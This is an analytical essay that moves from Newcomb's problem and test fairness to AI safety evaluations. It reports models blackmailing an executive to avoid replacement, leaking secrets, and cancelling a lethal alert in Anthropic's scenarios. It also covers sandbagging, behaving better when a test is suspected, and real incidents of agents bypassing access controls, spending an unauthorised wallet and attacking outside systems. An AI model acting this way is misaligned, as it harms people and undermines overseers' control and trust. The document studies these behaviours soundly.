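Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The agent's choice can't change what is already in box B, and taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not B contains the million. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only B, because people who do so nearly always find the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about everyone, those who take only B receive $990,000 on average and those who take both receive $11,000.

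According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981) argued that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and most of those who take only one leave with a million. On this view, a small payout isn't evidence that someone is irrational, just as a low score on a test with a wrong answer key isn't evidence that they are ignorant.

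Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward bad reasoning. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which always recommends the action that comes first in the alphabet. It usually gives terrible advice, but its followers would do very well if a predictor paid them and punished everyone else. The complaint that this problem rewards irrationality works because alphabetical decision theory is already known to be bad. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about which choice is rational, so making the same complaint assumes that one side is right.

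### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, not on the procedure that produced the behaviour or on what the agent would do in other problems. Two agents who would behave the same way in a fair problem therefore get the same outcome, or at least the same chance of each outcome.

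Suppose a predictor scans people's brains and fines everyone who follows causal decision theory $100. Two people could make the same choice for different reasons, and only one would be fined. This makes the problem unfair, so the fine is not evidence about which theory leads to better decisions. A problem in which a predictor gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is also unfair, because the money depends on a choice in a different problem.

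Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense. The predictor pays people who take only box B whether they do it on principle or out of superstition, as long as she can predict it. But this kind of fairness guarantees only that the payout follows from behaviour, not that it measures rationality. Someone who thinks rationality means choosing the best option given what is already in the boxes can agree that the problem is fair and still deny that it tests rationality.

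Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against taking both boxes by pointing out that followers of causal decision theory would gladly bind themselves to take only box B if they could do so before the predictor made her prediction. This suggests that causal decision theory recommends behaviour its own followers would rather not have. A defender can answer that a promise made before the prediction affects what goes into the box, while a choice made afterwards doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares also report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which their own theory, which recommends taking only box B, does worse than a rival. This gives their theory some support, but they judged for themselves which problems were fair.

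The definition gives less obvious results when a test asks for a solution to the Tower of Hanoi and gives zero to a correct program that would print every move. A program and a list of moves are different outputs, so the grader is still responding to behaviour. If the instructions clearly ask for a list, the test is fair by this definition. If they ask only for "a solution", a system may reasonably but wrongly believe that a program will do, which makes the zero unfair because the system's beliefs about the test aren't accurate. It would also be unfair for the grader to reject one of two identical correct lists because a program produced it.

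A test can meet this definition of fairness and still be a bad test. For example, a clearly worded request to list every move for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi treats all test-takers' output alike, even if the list is too long for any of them to write. The definition works well for identifying tests that single out a type of agent, but not for identifying impossible items or tests that measure the wrong thing.

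### Where behaviour and procedure meet

The definition relies on separating behaviour from procedure, which is hard when someone has to predict the behaviour. The predictor in Newcomb's problem may study how people think to work out what they will do, and her mistakes can then depend on how they think. Suppose that among people who take only box B, she is right about 99% of the impulsive ones but only 60% of those who deliberate. The impulsive ones then average $990,000 and the others $600,000. They all behave the same way, so this version of the problem isn't fair. For it to be fair, her error rate must be the same for everyone who makes the same choice.

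Yudkowsky and Soares raise a more difficult case against their own definition. Fiona follows functional decision theory, and a game punishes anyone who takes the same action as an exact copy of Fiona. The rule applies to everyone and refers only to actions, so the game seems to meet the definition. But Fiona always loses, because her copy does whatever she does, while other people can win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with what Carl, who follows causal decision theory, would get in a game against a copy of himself. They don't know how to construct this kind of comparison for unfair problems in general.

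An adversarially selected test is much like Fiona's game. The grader applies the same answer key to every model, but the adversary model is almost certain to do badly. Bowman and Dahl's proposal that people should try to fool each system separately resembles the suggested remedy.

### Whether a test may prescribe a method

An examiner who marks down a correct answer because of the method the system used breaks Yudkowsky and Soares's rule. But mathematics teachers have good reasons to ask pupils to show their working.

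An intelligent system can fail a test through bad luck. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the action most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if it sometimes fails. An examiner who looked only at the outcome of this game would rank the less intelligent player higher. Luck would average out over many different games, but when a test has only a few items, the reasoning can be better evidence than the results.

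Examiners may also want to rule out memorised answers. Legg and Hutter's measure places no restrictions on how an agent works inside. Leike and Hutter use a version in which distant rewards count for very little. They prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to any achievable score by looking up its first actions in a stored table and then repeating a single action forever. A large enough table would earn a nearly perfect score without any reasoning. The usual safeguard is to set new items that nobody could have stored, so that a bad method shows in the results. Wolpert observes that scientists accept contests with hidden test data, though they argue about almost every other assumption behind their learning methods. When examiners can't write enough new items, they can reasonably inspect the method instead.

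In other cases, the examiner also wants to test the method. A test of mental arithmetic has to forbid calculators. A test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure without help may require a list of moves, because even a correct program for generating them would not show that the model can carry out the procedure itself.

A test may prescribe a method when the method is part of the claim or needed as evidence for it, as long as the instructions say so. A school that teaches long division can fail a pupil for using a calculator, but a shop that only needs its bills added up correctly has no reason to object to one. When a test prescribes a method, the conclusion has to mention it too. If a model writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but makes mistakes when it lists the moves, the evaluator can report that it doesn't reliably carry out the moves by itself, but not that it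 can't solve the puzzle.

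## Failures on safety tests

A model that makes mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi has done worse than one that solves it. If the task is to break into a computer network, the model that makes mistakes may be the safer one to release. What a failure means for safety depends on which of three things the test measures:

- A dangerous-capability test measures whether a system can do something harmful, such as turn a software flaw into a working attack.
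- A propensity test measures whether a system tends to do something harmful when it gets the chance.
- A refusal or bias test measures whether a system's answers stay within certain limits, for example whether it declines harmful requests or avoids relying on stereotypes.

A model can have the propensity for a behavior without the capability, or the reverse. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down without knowing how, or might know how and never try.

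### When failure is good news

Failing a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the system lacks the ability. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous system look safe, and so does a refusal. The public version of GPT-6 Astra declines advanced cybersecurity tasks, so OpenAI switched off its safeguards before measuring its abilities. Astra then succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. An evaluator who tested the public version might have recorded a much lower score and learned only that it refuses.

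Developers also have less reason to look for such mistakes. When a harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding out why. But a low score on a dangerous-capability test makes a model easier to release, so a developer gains little by checking whether better elicitation would have raised it.

In the earlier example, which assumed a 50% chance that no test-taker could pass, one failure left a 35% probability that the system had the ability. If the ability were arithmetic, the result would be inconclusive, but a 35% probability that a system can attack hospital computers is far too high to treat it as harmless.

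A system might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model did worse when it learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at avoiding oversight when told to.

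Some safety tests don't distinguish inability from restraint. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and gives credit both for refusing and for not knowing. Ai2 found that models with stronger general reasoning had much lower WMDP scores (a correlation of −0.89), so a weak model can look safe because it knows little. The difference matters because a user may get around a refusal by rewording the request, but rewording can't elicit knowledge the model lacks.

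On refusal and bias tests, a lack of ability can look like misconduct. Scores on the stereotype benchmark BBQ correlate much more strongly with reasoning ability than with safety. A landlord who uses a low-scoring model to sort applications may treat people unfairly whatever the cause of the low score, so the failure counts against using the model for that job. But it is weak evidence that the model is prejudiced, and better reading comprehension might fix it.

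### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known propensity test is in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which covered 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an assistant that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and was about to replace Alex with another model later that day. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was moving towards a more global outlook.

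Each model went through the scenario 100 times. In a second version, the instructions gave Alex no goal, and the emails stated that the replacement had the same priorities as Alex but performed better. The table shows how often some of the models tried to blackmail Kyle.

| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
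| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

Anthropic also ran a control version with neither a threat nor conflicting goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. In another scenario, a supposed rival company asked for secret defence blueprints. Alex's job was safe, but its goal conflicted with its employer's new direction. All 16 models leaked the blueprints, at rates from 4% to 100% of runs.

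### Was the scenario fair?

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Herb Terrace studied recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that researchers may lead models towards bad behaviour in a similar way. They object that the blackmail scenario was contrived, closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They argue that such a scenario shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but reveals little about how often they would do so in the real world.

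Anthropic deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. This concentrated any misconduct in a single act that the researchers could count and compare across models. But Alex could always choose the harmless option of accepting replacement. The scenario therefore differs from the river crossings that nobody could solve, because a system could pass by refusing to blackmail people.

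The emails also put the affair and the replacement side by side. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later. A model trained on stories might use the affair because such details usually matter in stories. The control version is some evidence against this, since it also contained the affair and no model used it. But the control gave the models no motive for blackmail, and a blackmail plot needs both the secret and the motive. Hiding the same emails among hundreds of dull ones would be a better check.

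Another objection is that the models were just following instructions. If researchers give a model a goal and then show it a harmful way to reach that goal, the model may be obeying an implied instruction rather than scheming. The two columns of the table help to test this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never blackmailed Kyle when they had no assigned goal, so obedience may well explain much of what they did. It can't explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him 86% of the time without an assigned goal.

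Summerfield and colleagues also say that studies of scheming often lack control conditions, although they note that not all their criticisms apply to every paper. This criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's study, which had a control. But they also suggest another kind of control, in which a model faces an equally sharp conflict over something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavered just as much over desserts, some alarming results might reflect confusion over conflicting instructions.

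Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often, so the rates for those two models are a poor basis for calling them worse than other companies' models. But the revisions can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle just as often as Claude Opus 4.

Despite these flaws, the study shows that safety training in 2025 did not reliably prevent such acts. It doesn't show how common the acts were. Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time and did not expect these scenarios to be common.

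### Models that never misbehave

Some newer models pass the same scenarios every time. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine models through 24 versions of Anthropic's blackmail, leaking and lethal-harm scenarios, with 20 runs of each. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and the small model GPT-5.4-nano never took the harmful action. The other six, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, took it in at least some runs.

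A clean record over 480 runs limits the true rate on these scenarios to about 0.6%, with 95% confidence, if the runs are independent. For any one version, 20 clean runs are still compatible with a rate of 14%. The bigger question is why the rate fell, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- The models may behave better in general.
- They may be familiar with this test, because Anthropic published its code and many people wrote about the results.
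- They may recognise that they are being tested and behave well for that reason.

The explanations predict different results. A model that behaves better in general should also pass new scenarios with different stories, while one that has only learned to avoid this story may fail them. A model that passes because it recognises tests should do worse as the scenarios become harder to tell from real work.

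Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their study can't rule out that models recognized the scenarios. The pattern across models is suggestive but not decisive. All three models with clean records come from Anthropic or OpenAI, while a large model from another developer still misbehaved, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Those two companies may have trained their models to behave better, or trained them on similar scenarios.

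Asking models how they would behave would not settle whether a test failure should count against them. Blandfort and Pawar described the situations in nine evaluations to models and asked them to predict their own behaviour. Across the evaluations, the predictions had almost no correlation (0.04) with how the models behaved. Models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

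### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Anthropic looked for its effects by adding a notice to the blackmail scenario. The notice told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before it acted. These are the results of 500 runs:

| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
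|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | not given |

If the model behaves worse when it takes a situation to be real, artificial tests may make it look safer than it is. The usual complaint is the opposite, that contrived scenarios exaggerate the danger. But the researchers didn't control in which runs the model took the scenario to be real. If the model read the emails carelessly in some runs, it might have both missed the signs of a test and acted more rashly, in which case the belief wouldn't be the cause. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its action.

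Even in runs where the model took the situation for real, the blackmail rate was lower than the 86% and 96% without the notice, so the notice itself may have made the model more cautious by raising the question of whether the situation was real. Researchers could get clearer evidence by adding or removing unrealistic details at random and comparing the results.

Newer models often say they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI published results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's runs at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (how well its conduct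 matches what people intend), because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and testing lasted only three days.

If a model recognises tests only some of the time, a strong tendency to misbehave will still show up over enough runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it believes are real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises half of its tests at random. It will misbehave in 5% of all test runs, and the chance that it never misbehaves in 100 runs is below 1%. But if a scenario contains an obvious giveaway, the model may recognise it every time, and then even a million clean runs would reveal nothing about how it acts in real situations.

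OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. Each model took over at the last step, and another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The gap should have narrowed if awareness explained Astra's better record. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better on such tasks, although a model can notice a test without writing that down.

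*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's improvement over Sol looks like the result of patching known failures one at a time. It relies partly on the claim that minor flags were almost equally common in the two models, but in OpenAI's figures they fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials, however, became more frequent. Either patching or broader training that worked better in some areas than in others could produce such uneven progress.

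A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. If it believes its surroundings are simulated, it may attack whatever it finds, and those surroundings may be real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but couldn't tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. The institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

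### Ambiguous instructions

An AI system can do something that looks harmful because it interpreted unclear instructions in a reasonable way. If someone asks an agent to clear out old files and it deletes a folder they wanted to keep, it may have misunderstood the request. A tester can check by making the instructions explicit and running the test again.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra couldn't reach any real systems, but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and the instructions didn't specify whether the model could use it. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. After the institute made the ban on internet access more explicit, Astra attacked outside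 targets in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

Nearly all of the misconduct therefore depended on the gap in the instructions, but the gap only partly excuses it. Someone told nothing about the internet might reasonably assume that they may use it, but not that they may sabotage a stranger's software. Astra also thought about the limits of the exercise, often asked for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

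In Anthropic's study, the same check left more of the behaviour unexplained. When the instructions told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Uncertainty about whether blackmail was allowed can't explain the remaining 37%.

Testers can also check whether a model misunderstood a scenario by removing its motive to cause harm. In an extreme version of Anthropic's scenario, Kyle was stuck in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Some models cancelled it in more than 1% of runs even without a motive to let Kyle die. Anthropic took this as a sign that these models had misunderstood the situation and excluded them, leaving ten of the 16. Of those ten, Claude Opus 4 cancelled the alert in 65% of runs when it had a motive, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in about 0%.

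### Incidents on real systems

The most direct answer to the charge that the tests are artificial is that AI systems have also misbehaved outside invented stories. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents broke instructions or took unauthorised actions. Some of these happened during tests but affected real systems outside the company.

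In one case, a government website blocked a model's first request for data during a research task. The model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from the wallet to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether this was allowed and decided the funds were "effectively abandoned".

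Like the models in Anthropic's scenarios, these two raised ethical doubts and went ahead anyway, even though nobody had written a plot around them or steered them towards a particular crime. That makes such behaviour harder to dismiss as a product of contrived fiction. But these models broke rules to complete their assignments, not to avoid being replaced. Their cases support the claim that models under pressure to finish a task may ignore restrictions, but they give much less support to the high blackmail rates.

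The cases also don't show how often this happens. Nobody can calculate a rate from 19 incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, and some incidents probably went unnoticed. OpenAI discovered three of the four most recently published cases months after they happened. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that leaves out tests designed to provoke misconduct, warns that companies may have missed or failed to report much more severe incidents.

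An incident can also suggest a better test. Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* how several models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control in July and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Difficult ExploitGym problems had played a central part in the incident, so OpenAI built a test from some of the hardest ones. It placed a second copy of each answer in a part of the testing system that the model had no permission to attack. Breaking into that part was easier than solving the assigned problem.

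In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at its maximum reasoning setting. Astra solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately at that setting. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on traps built for this test, though its training penalises cheating in general.

The drop is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to take this kind of shortcut, but much weaker evidence that it respects limits in general. As OpenAI acknowledges, the test used only two planted targets and one kind of task. Astra also often wondered whether the problems were intentionally impossible, so it may have suspected a trap. Its rate of zero on this test did not hold in other tests. Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of the UK institute's runs when the instructions did not say whether this was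 allowed. In one of the replayed coding tasks, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

### Acting on a small probability

Evidence can be too weak to show that a system is unsafe and still be strong enough to justify a precaution. Let p be the probability that the system will cause some harm, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking when

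p × H > C

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of preventing it, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is above 1%. At 2%, the expected harm is twice that burden, so someone can reasonably take the precaution while being 98% confident that the harm will never happen.

Failure on a flawed test can still justify precautions. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and the model then misbehaves in a contrived scenario. If a model with the tendency is four times as likely to misbehave there as one without it, the probability rises to about 2%. The test hasn't shown that the model is dangerous, but the developer would be right to require human approval before the model does anything irreversible.

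The calculation should also include the harm done by false alarms. At a probability of 2%, 49 out of 50 such precautions will be unnecessary. OpenAI admits that its extra checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer networks. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that a flag means someone should review what an agent did, not that the agent disobeyed.

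Too many alerts can also make a precaution less effective. Reviewers who have dismissed 49 harmless alerts may barely look at the fiftieth. A precaution that prevents only a share e of the harm is worth taking when p × e × H > C. If reviewers catch only one real problem in ten, the threshold for p rises from 1% to 10%, and the 2% risk no longer justifies the reviews.

Exaggerated warnings can also damage researchers' credibility. Summerfield and colleagues recall that funders withdrew from ape-language research after Terrace published his negative results. Developers can make this less likely by describing the evidence accurately. A company that delays a release over a 2% risk can report the risk as 2% without calling its model a blackmailer.

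The rule is hard to use when the imagined harm is enormous. If the harm would be a million times as bad as the burden of the precaution, a one-in-a-million probability is enough to justify the precaution, and no practical test can show that a risk is smaller than that. Even after 480 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%. Applied mechanically, the rule would then require a precaution against every disaster anyone can describe. It works better for choosing between precautions with measurable effects.

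OpenAI tested one such precaution, a policy requiring models to ask the user before taking certain consequential actions, on office tasks designed to induce mistakes. The share of tasks with a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. If one harmful outcome is 100 times as bad as the burden of applying the policy to one task, the policy's benefit is 10.8 times its burden for Sol but only 0.4 times for Astra. If a harmful outcome is 1,000 times as bad, the policy is worth having for both.
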